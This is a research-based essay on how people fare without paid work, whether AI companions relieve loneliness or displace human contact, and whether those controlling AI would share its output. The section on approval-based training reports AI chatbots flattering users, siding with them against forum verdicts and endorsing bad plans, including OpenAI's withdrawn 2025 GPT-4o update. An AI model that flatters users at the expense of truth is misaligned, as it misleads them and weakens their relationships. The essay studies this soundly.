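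At that rate, a prize would have to be about 400,000 dollars to match the 0.3 points that unemployed Germans gained by retiring. This is a rough comparison between different kinds of people in two countries, but it suggests that a change in what others expect of someone can help them as much as a large prize. The Swedish figure may also overstate how much money would help if everyone became richer together, because a winner gains security and also becomes richer relative to the neighbours.

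In studies in Sweden and the United States, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under 400,000 dollars, which few people could live on for the rest of their lives. But in one American study the average was 7.2 million dollars, and the winners who kept working had won 5.2 million on average. They used some of the money to work less, for instance by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave. Over their lives, winners give up about 11 dollars of earnings for every 100 dollars they win.

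Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that work has value beyond pay. It does show that people expect to miss their jobs. Whether they would is less certain, because people often mispredict how a change would feel, as healthy people did with life on dialysis. A lottery winner who quit would also have friends who were still at work, which would not be true if nobody needed a job.

In the largest American trial of regular payments, OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month for three years, starting in late 2020. Another 2,000 people received 50 dollars a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payment led people to work one to two hours less a week, and that their leisure time grew more than any other use of their time. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced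 stress and mental distress in the first year but not the second. Physical health didn't improve.

The trial is weak evidence about life without work, because few people can live on $12,000 a year and all the participants knew the payments would stop. Its results do match the Swedish study's finding that extra money has little lasting effect on mental health. Chan and colleagues call purely material help such as a basic income valuable but "highly insufficient". The refugee camps are the best evidence for this judgement, but it is too strong for people whose main problem is that they can't pay the rent.

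### Living on a state or a spouse

The Gulf states give many of their citizens government jobs because they can afford to. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. In a 2025 review, Ebshoy Mikhaeil and Adam Okulicz-Kozaryn found that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private ones, but they didn't report the size of the difference. Public jobs there have also paid better, been more secure and been less demanding, and any of these could explain the difference. The comparison also excludes people without jobs, so it can't show whether a citizen with a light government job is happier than one who received the same salary without working.

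There is better evidence from America that government-created jobs can do good. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed jobless young men on conservation work. Anna Aizer and colleagues (2020) found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent, although their wages didn't rise in the short run. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a later programme, gave similar results. Much of the benefit may have come from skills and a better start in the job market, which would matter less in an economy without a job market.

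How well people live on a spouse's income is closely tied to whether they want to live that way. Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues (2017) compared mothers' employment with their preferences and found that those who stayed at home but wanted to work were doing worst. They fared worse even than mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. The study was observational, so unhappiness may have made some mothers, employed or not, want a different life.

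Dependence can be comfortable until the support ends. When couples divorce after the age of fifty, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. Liana Sayer and colleagues (2011) found that women with jobs were more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones, so having their own income matters most when things go wrong. A citizen who lives on state payments is vulnerable in the same way, and she can't leave the state as she could leave a marriage.

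### If everyone stopped, or only a third

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences between these groups to three factors. People do better if they chose to stop working and still have control over their lives, if something else gives them what their jobs gave them, and if the people around them don't look down on them for not working and a safety net protects them. These factors can be used to make predictions, but the predictions are at best informed guesses.

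If a rich country paid everyone a comfortable income for life, and everyone chose to give up their job over ten years, average mood would probably rise a little, because people would swap working hours for leisure and wouldn't have to worry about bills. Life satisfaction should hold up about as well as it does among people who choose to retire, and the expectation that adults work would weaken as fewer people worked. Some people would feel less purpose and others more, depending on their old jobs.

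The first jobs people gave up might be the ones they would miss least. O'Neill and colleagues report earlier findings, based on data from 2013, that jobs which are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks and found that they most wanted AI to take over the ones they considered pointless, often paperwork. But those workers expected to keep the rest of their jobs, so the survey doesn't show that they would want to stop working altogether.

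Substitutes for paid work would be harder to find than they are for today's retirees. Volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated, and in a post-instrumental world a food bank or a school would have no practical need for their help. People who disliked life without paid work could return to it only early on, before the firms had closed.

Suppose AI takes the jobs of a third of workers within a few years, and the government replaces their lost wages in full. These people didn't choose to stop working, and their neighbours still go to work. Their daily mood might suffer little, but their life satisfaction and mental health would probably fall, more for men than for women. Many of those who kept their jobs would fear losing them next.

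National average life satisfaction could stay the same even if a third of workers were displaced and felt useless. If each of them lost 0.3 points of life satisfaction, the average across all workers would fall by only 0.1. At the Swedish rate, about $140,000 in additional wealth per person would offset that fall.

Job losses might hurt people less if they were concentrated in some places. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed people in Britain suffer less when their partners, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work. But according to a footnote in the review, job loss raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high, so having unemployed neighbours may comfort people without protecting their health.

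The German findings suggest that letting displaced workers of fifty or fifty-five retire officially would be a cheap remedy. It would probably work less well for the young. Neighbours may respect pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves, and people who still had to work might resent someone who retired at thirty.

### What nobody has been able to observe

Every group in these studies lived in a society where most other adults worked or expected to. Retirees had worked, lottery winners could compare themselves with colleagues, and other people produced what all of them consumed. These studies therefore cannot show how satisfied people would be if nobody needed to work and nobody thought less of them for not working.

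Marienthal and the Rohingya camps are partial exceptions, because most people there had no job. The villagers still became listless, and many refugees preferred unpaid work to money for little effort, which suggests that shared unemployment is not enough to remove the shame of being idle. But both groups were poor, and the refugees had survived mass violence, so their distress has other obvious causes. Both had also grown up expecting to work, and a norm learned in childhood may last long after the jobs have gone.

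We lack evidence about people who grow up without expecting to do paid work. Young Gulf citizens may come closest, since many have preferred to stay unemployed until the government has a post for them, and their families or the state can often support them in the meantime. But they still expect to get a job. A better test would need a generation whose parents had never worked either.

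## Whether artificial companions support human care or displace it

Anyone who gives up a job has to find company elsewhere. Kai-Fu Lee and Alex Imas expect other people to provide it, since both think much of the emotional side of care will stay human even if machines do the rest. But many people already turn to machines for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT, while a few used companion systems, which are AI products for conversation, affection or emotional support.

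A companion system could support human care by comforting someone until a friend is free, or by encouraging them to ring the friend. It could displace care if people who already feel comforted stop contacting one another, or if families or governments decide that a lonely old man with a chatbot needs fewer visits. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether companion systems reduce users' contact with other people.

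### The same words from a person and from a machine

In 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova and two colleagues ran four experiments in which 556 people judged written replies to strangers who had described a personal experience. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies by people, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with over 6,000 participants, that kept the wording of messages the same and varied only who people believed had written them. People found AI-written messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them.

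These results are compatible because the first compares different replies, while the second compares the same reply under two labels. Suppose readers who don't know the source rate a tired friend's reply 60 out of 100 and a machine's reply 75. If learning that a machine wrote the second reply lowers its rating by 8 points, it still rates higher than the friend's reply, 67 to 60, but lower than the 75 it would have received if the friend had written it.

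Sympathetic words can help by showing that the reply fits what someone said, and perhaps by helping them see their trouble differently. A machine can do this well. Sympathetic words also help because they are evidence that somebody cares enough to spend time on the person. A friend who writes "I'm so sorry" at midnight has stayed up to do it, but a machine can produce the same sentence for a million people at once, so its reply isn't evidence of that kind of care. Rubin and colleagues found that whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most when it emphasised shared feeling and care, which is consistent with this explanation. People also thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped with it, much as they discount art they believe AI made.

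Participants were even willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. This supports Lee's claim that people want emotional support from other people. But someone who can't sleep for worry may be less patient than a volunteer in an experiment, and people who prefer human sympathy may not have anyone to offer it.

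### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best-known evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2026. In one experiment, they had people spend fifteen minutes in one of several ways and rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| How people spent fifteen minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
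|---|---|---|---|
| Texting another participant | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| Texting a chatbot | 54 | 34 | 27 |
| Texting a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 43 | 33 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 |

The chatbot did about as well as a person, but the person was a stranger from a website for small paid tasks. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question. The results were similar when the researchers added most of the excluded people back.

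The people who mistook the chatbot for a human were in much the same position as Marta, whose neighbour took money to act as her friend. Their loneliness fell the most, which a hedonist would count in favour of the deception. However, they started the loneliest, so their loneliness had more room to fall. Nearly two thirds of the people the researchers tried to fool also realised that they were talking to a chatbot.

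A longer experiment tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, one group talked for fifteen minutes a day to Jessie, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported how lonely they felt each day. In the chatbot group, 23 per cent dropped out, leaving 314 people; in the control group, 14 per cent did, leaving 362. Jessie's users rated their loneliness at an average of 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it.

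The relief seems to have mostly worn off by the next day. The control group, which had no chatbot, had average loneliness scores of 37 on the second day, 35 on the third and 33 on the fifth, about the same as Jessie's users had before their conversations. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that even a daily questionnaire may have felt like someone checking in.

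Another experiment compared three chatbots built on the same model with different instructions to find out what reduced loneliness. After fifteen minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who used a formal assistant. It did not fall among those whose chatbot could only do arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar. The three groups' average ratings of how heard they felt were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. People can evidently feel heard by a chatbot even when they know it is a program, at least during a fifteen-minute conversation.

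UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 students in their first term at university. Every day, students in one group each texted another new student, those in the second texted a supportive chatbot, and those in the third wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person.

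The comparison somewhat favored the student partners. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review of research on companions, the paired students had met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But being able to meet in person is part of what a fellow student offers. Students who text each other for two weeks may keep each other company after the experiment ends, by having lunch together or introducing each other to friends.

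### Weeks and months of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers split them into nine groups by format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or any they liked). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

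On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one and the time of year could have caused both. People who chatted for longer did worse, but the differences were tiny. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than an average user who had started equally lonely. Participants also chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting.

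Kirk and colleagues could test cause and effect more directly because they controlled how warm the AI was. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to create five versions. The coldest version was formal, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed great interest in the user. The 2,028 adults from their survey each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished.

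In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in the future. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate one extra case of this for every eleven people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. Kent Berridge also found a split between wanting and liking in rats.

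The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but by less as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, users of the warm and cold versions did not differ in emotional health or in a combined measure of loneliness and social contact. A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared using the companion chatbot Replika with playing word games among 183 people over three weeks. It found no overall effect on their social lives.

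These trials may have been too short and involved too little use to detect displacement. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and a three-week habit is unlikely to end a friendship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people partly explained the link. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users took part at the end, and the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so some people may have kept using one because their friendships were already failing.

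Taking AI away from people who already use it is a better test of habitual use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking access. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small difference. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent no less time working, but their mood and general well-being didn't change. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, although they could use AI again.

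For 84 per cent of these people, the main use of AI was practical, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Although they weren't using AI for company, it seems to have displaced human contact by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. Some participants began asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas. A daughter who rings her mother to ask how long to cook a chicken may stay on the phone for half an hour, though neither would think of the call as care.

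Participants in the trial knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI may have reported becoming more sociable because they expected to. Only 74 per cent of the control group finished, compared with 86 per cent of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers, but such adjustments can't rule out that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. Among those who gave up AI for two weeks, about as many said their social lives had changed little or not at all as said they had improved.

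There is good evidence that artificial companions provide brief relief, but little good evidence that the relief lasts. The evidence that AI reduces human contact is suggestive, and the best of it concerns ordinary assistants rather than companions.

### People who have no one

For someone with nobody to talk to, the alternative to an artificial companion may be no conversation at all. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, fifteen minutes of doing nothing made people lonelier. A companion that relieves loneliness for only an hour could still be worth having every evening, as a painkiller is for someone with chronic back pain.

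In some cases the benefit may be much greater. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and the students had chosen to use Replika, so we can't tell how many would have recovered anyway. Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of some young users have led to lawsuits. A product could help most people in despair and still endanger a few, and trials that recruit from the general population are too small to detect either effect.

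Companions might also help shy people practise conversation. A man who dreads the telephone could rehearse a call with a chatbot that won't laugh at him or tell anyone. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, automated classifiers judged that 19 per cent of messages from the text version of ChatGPT suggested ways to develop social skills and 15 per cent suggested doing something with other people, but Fang and colleagues don't report whether anyone followed the advice.

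Practice in talking to a chatbot may not carry over to talking with people, because the chatbot's patient replies leave out much of what makes conversation hard, such as friends who get bored, disagree or have troubles of their own. Researchers could test this by having one group of shy people practise with a chatbot and another with each other, then counting how many invitations each group made over the next six months.

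The Canadian trial suggests another remedy for some of these people. The students who felt better were texting others who were also new to the university, and pairing them cost almost nothing. When two lonely people can be put in touch, that seems worth trying before giving each a chatbot. In an abundant society many people would have free afternoons, so such pairs should be easier to arrange. Artificial companions would still be useful in the middle of the night, or for people with something they are too ashamed to tell anyone they might meet.

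### How training on approval produces flattery

The way a maker trains a companion partly determines whether it encourages someone to ring a friend or keeps them talking. Training can also make an AI system sycophantic without anyone intending it. A sycophantic system tends to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

1. The company shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer, or counts how often users press a thumbs-up button.
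2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will approve of.
3. It adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the reward model.

If people like flattery even slightly, the reward model will score flattering replies a little higher, and the third step can turn that small difference into a large one. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over an equally useful frank one 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of flattering by 1.5 to the power *k*, where *k* increases as the company pushes harder for a high score. At *k* = 10, a chatbot that used to flatter half the time would give about 58 flattering replies for every frank one, making about 98 per cent of its replies flattering. Real training also rewards accuracy and other qualities, which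 can limit the flattery.

A company can get the same result by testing two versions of a chatbot and keeping the one that brings more people back. Timing also matters. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warm models are most appealing. Their participants gradually came to like the cold versions more, so a company that waited a month before asking might train a less ingratiating product.

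OpenAI made this kind of mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

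The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

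Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a frank chatbot. On scales from 1 to 7, those who talked to the flattering one were about 1 point more convinced they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. One likely reason is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often. Yet people rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If a company used those ratings for training, the next version would flatter more.

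The experiment measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought the quarrel over alone. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect both the flattering chatbot making people less willing to apologise and the frank one making them more willing. The result still matters for human care, because friendships and marriages depend on people making up after quarrels. A longer study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel like more effort and less satisfying over time.

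### Companions and soma

In the trials lasting a few weeks, conversations with artificial companions lifted people's mood but didn't improve their social lives. The effect is fairly similar to that of soma in *Brave New World*, which would have ended Bernard Marx's anger at the two men discussing Lenina without changing the men. A man who talks to a companion every evening is in a similar position if he feels better for an hour but has no more friends at the end of the year.

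Unlike soma, an artificial companion can respond to the cause of someone's distress. It could ask Bernard what had happened and help him work out what to say to the two men, which would make it more like the moksha-medicine in Huxley's *Island*. But a flattering companion could be worse than soma. The Controllers want citizens to get along, and soma calms their quarrels. A chatbot that always takes its user's side may calm him after a quarrel with his sister but leave the two of them not speaking.

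Mustapha Mond and his colleagues distribute soma to keep order, but a company can end up with a flattering chatbot without wanting docile users, because competition can lead it to give people what they approve of. Sam Altman makes this complaint about social media feeds. Competition also makes some faults easier to correct, but only those that users notice and dislike. Users of GPT-4o could complain in public and switch to a rival, and OpenAI gave in within days. But most people in the experiments preferred moderate warmth and flattery, so a firm that offered less of either might lose customers to one that offered more.

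The freedom to stop distinguishes AI companions from soma less than it first appears, because Huxley's citizens can refuse soma too. Bernard does, but he has little else to turn to in a society without families. People who use AI mainly for practical tasks can often manage without it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81 per cent of those who finished the two weeks had kept to the ban, though they had volunteered and earned 80 dollars by doing so. Someone whose companion is his only confidant would give up much more. The company that runs it could also change its personality, raise the price or close it down without giving him a say.

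An artificial companion is therefore most like soma for people who have no human company to return to. That makes the second kind of displacement especially worrying. If a care home cut its staff because the residents seemed content with their chatbots, the residents would have fewer people to turn to, and any who later wanted to stop using the chatbots would find it harder.

### China's rules on human-like services

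China has tried to use the law to protect users' freedom to stop using AI companions. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, published rules for human-like AI services (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules took effect on 15 July. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). The rules also limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

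IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the rules to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people. The rules' official aims are broader and include protecting national security as well as users' rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A government that regulates what companions may say could use the same power to persuade users itself.

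Early evidence of an effect concerns what companies offer. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. This doesn't show whether people who used those agents turned to friends, other chatbots or nobody. Finding out would require surveying the same users before and after the change about whom they saw and how they felt.

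Making companion apps easy to quit helps someone who wants to leave an app that keeps messaging him, but it does much less for someone who stays because he has nobody else to talk to.

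## Whether those who control AI would share, pacify or coerce

A company that runs a lonely man's chatbot can change it or switch it off without asking him. Whoever controlled the machines that made everything would have similar power over food, housing and medicine. They might share the output, keep people quiet with shallow pleasures, or use force. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains an argument that rulers would refuse to share even if they could easily do so.

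### Why Oceania destroys what it makes

Winston Smith, the main character of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, works at the Ministry of Truth in London, where he rewrites old newspapers so that the ruling Party seems always to have been right. He starts a diary and an affair with a colleague, Julia, both of which are forbidden. O'Brien, a senior official who pretends to be a rebel, sends him a banned book supposedly written by the Party's main enemy, Emmanuel Goldstein. The book explains why Oceania, the state the Party rules, is still poor although it has had machines for generations.

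1. Machines could have ended hunger, overwork and disease within a few generations, and for about fifty years they did raise living standards.
2. A hierarchy could not survive general comfort. People with leisure and security would learn to think for themselves, notice that the ruling minority had no function, and get rid of it.
3. Rulers who want to stay in power therefore need most people to be poor and ignorant.
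4. They can't achieve this by giving up machines or closing factories. A backward country would be helpless in a war, and obviously unnecessary hardship provokes opposition.
5. So they keep the factories running and destroy the products in a war that never ends.

The book's example is the Floating Fortress, a warship that takes as much labour to build as several hundred cargo ships. The Party eventually scraps each one and builds another. Nobody can win the war, because each of the three super-states is too strong for the other two combined. Digging holes and refilling them would waste labour equally well, but war also frightens people into handing all power to a few. The Party keeps even its own members short of goods, because small privileges matter more when everyone has little.

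The argument's weakest claim is that comfort leads to revolt. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) compared countries with their own past and found no sign that growing richer had made them more democratic. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, while the country went from poor to very rich. But the argument only requires that rulers fear comfort would weaken their control. In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond holds back labour-saving inventions out of a similar fear.

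Rulers with advanced AI could use up a surplus without a war by putting it into more machines and computing power, and they could describe this as investment for everyone's benefit.

### Telescreens, Newspeak and O'Brien

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party watches its members through telescreens, which show propaganda and let the Thought Police see and hear whoever is in the room. It pays much less attention to the proles, the 85 per cent of the population who do the manual work. According to the banned book in the novel, this is because the Party thinks proles have no intellect to worry about. The cost of watching so many people would be another good reason.

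In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Inner Party has six million members, slightly under 2 per cent of the population. The proles make up about 85 per cent, so the whole Party must have at least 45 million members. If one officer could watch ten people at once for eight hours a day, watching every member continuously would take more than 13 million officers, over twice the size of the Inner Party. The Thought Police manage with fewer because members never know when someone is watching. AI that can follow speech and recognise faces would remove this limit, so a regime could watch the proles as well.

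The Party also removes words every year from Newspeak, its new version of English, so that by about 2050 nobody will be able to argue for a heresy. "All men are equal" would mean only that all men are the same size or strength, which is plainly false. This is the least convincing of the Party's methods, because people invent words for what they want to say. Chinese internet users, for example, began referring to censorship as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official word "harmony".

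Orwell's dystopia includes the methods of control that people associate with Huxley. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party gives the masses, or proles, trashy entertainment and false news, which Newspeak calls prolefeed. Machines compose their popular songs. The Party also kills any proles who seem clever enough to cause trouble, but it mostly keeps the proles distracted and saves its closest attention for the 15 per cent who run the state.

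In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien tortures Winston in the Ministry of Love and asks him why the Party wants power. Winston guesses that it rules people for their own good. Mond, in *Brave New World*, would have given much the same answer, but O'Brien calls it stupid and increases the pain. "The object of power is power", he says. He thinks a ruler can be sure of someone's obedience only by making him suffer, because a man who obeys happily may just be doing what he wants.

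This conflicts with O'Brien's other aim, which is for Winston to love the Party's leader, Big Brother, of his own free will. O'Brien succeeds. Faced with a cage of hungry rats, Winston begs his captors to use them on Julia instead, and by the last page he loves Big Brother. By O'Brien's test, the Party can be less sure of Winston's obedience after this than when he resisted.

Few real rulers talk like O'Brien. Most say, and many believe, that they serve their nation or some other cause. But people who will do anything to keep power are more likely to keep it, so a regime can come to behave like the Party even if its leaders believe their motives are nobler.

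### The argument between Huxley and Orwell

Orwell criticised Huxley's rulers before he created his own in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Freedom and Happiness* (1946), he reviewed *We*, Yevgeny Zamyatin's Russian novel of the early 1920s, and said *Brave New World* must be partly derived from it. Orwell also owed a good deal to *We*, and Deutscher (1955) argued that he borrowed the main elements of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from it.

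The people in *We* have numbers instead of names and live in glass houses, where the police can easily watch them. Their government believes that happiness and freedom are incompatible. It executes rebels in public and uses X-rays to remove other people's imagination.

Orwell thought *We* showed a better understanding of politics than *Brave New World*. He complained that Huxley's rulers neither exploit anyone nor enjoy bullying, so they have "no strong motive for staying at the top", and he doubted that such a pointless society could last. Mond, one of those rulers, does have a motive because he fears another war, but he sacrificed his work in physics to rule. Nothing in the system ensures that his successors will feel the same duty, and one of them could use the same conditioning to make people worship him.

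Huxley, who had once taught Orwell French at Eton, wrote to him in October 1949 after reading his novel. In the letter, which Open Culture reproduces, he doubted that rulers could keep a boot on people's faces indefinitely. He expected them to discover within a generation that training infants and hypnotising people with the help of drugs worked better than clubs and prisons. He thought that making people love their servitude would satisfy the lust for power, the motive Orwell had found missing, as completely as flogging them.

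Huxley's timetable was wrong. The CIA tested drugs and hypnosis on people in the 1950s and 1960s and never found a reliable way to control them. His argument from efficiency is better, but it works only if rulers care about waste. According to the banned book in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, governments that could lose a war had to respect facts and use labour well. Nobody can conquer Oceania, so it can be inefficient at everything except policing thought. The World State has no rivals either, and it too wastes labour on purpose. Huxley's prediction therefore fits competing governments better than it fits the world government in his own novel.

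The American critic Neil Postman made the contrast famous in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985). He wrote that Orwell feared what people hate would ruin them, while Huxley feared what they love would, and he thought television showed that Huxley was right about America. The contrast is useful, but it leaves out the mass entertainment ("prolefeed") in Orwell's novel and the exile of misfits in Huxley's.

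### What autocrats do now

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman provide the best evidence for Huxley's side. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), they classified autocrats by how much violence they used and how much opposition they tolerated. The share ruling mainly by fear fell from 60 per cent of those who took power in the 1970s to fewer than 10 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s, while the share ruling mainly by manipulating information rose from 13 to 53 per cent. The manipulators hold elections and allow a few critical newspapers, but make sure most people hear that the leader is competent.

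They think rulers gave up mass terror partly because modern economies need educated workers and foreign trade, which terror drives away. If machines replaced the educated workers, rulers would have one less reason to avoid terror. Rulers can also return to harsher repression. Vladimir Putin relied mostly on manipulation in his early years in power, but after Russia invaded the whole of Ukraine in 2022, his government shut down most remaining independent media and threatened people who spread "false" information about the army with up to fifteen years in prison.

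In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. Weather that usually brings people out to protest then led to less unrest in areas where the police had bought more of the technology. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology deters protest, though it doesn't show whether people became more content or just more careful.

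Surveillance may also make governments less generous. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly happy, and that surveillance lets it arrest a few people instead. If he is right, better AI surveillance would weaken one selfish reason to share.

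Indifference also helps censors. In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others read blocked foreign news. But some students were rewarded for answering quizzes about that news, and they kept reading it after the rewards stopped and became more critical of the government.

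AI can also help a government to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part and could hear other views afterwards. A state chatbot might have more influence where people had few other sources of information, or less if they knew who ran it.

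AI is also beginning to help with surveillance itself. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring social media. According to the operators' material, the tool looked for posts about protests in Western countries and reported them to Chinese security services. Because this material was a sales pitch, it is poor evidence that the tool worked, though it does show what the sellers thought their customers wanted.

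The evidence suggests that governments combine these methods more often than they rely on just one. Propaganda and entertainment keep most people from objecting, surveillance finds those who object anyway, and force is needed against only a few. This makes Guriev and Treisman's figures harder to interpret, because a regime that watches people closely enough may kill and imprison fewer of them without leaving them any freer.

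### When rulers need neither workers nor soldiers

Every government in these studies still depended on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence has protected people more than they realise. Citizens influence their government when they vote, but also without trying, because it can't function unless they work, pay taxes and mostly obey the law. States educated their people and gave them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

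Citizens would lose much of their influence if AI took over their work, even if nobody planned it. Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI, as Dean Ball also warned, and successful companies could use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

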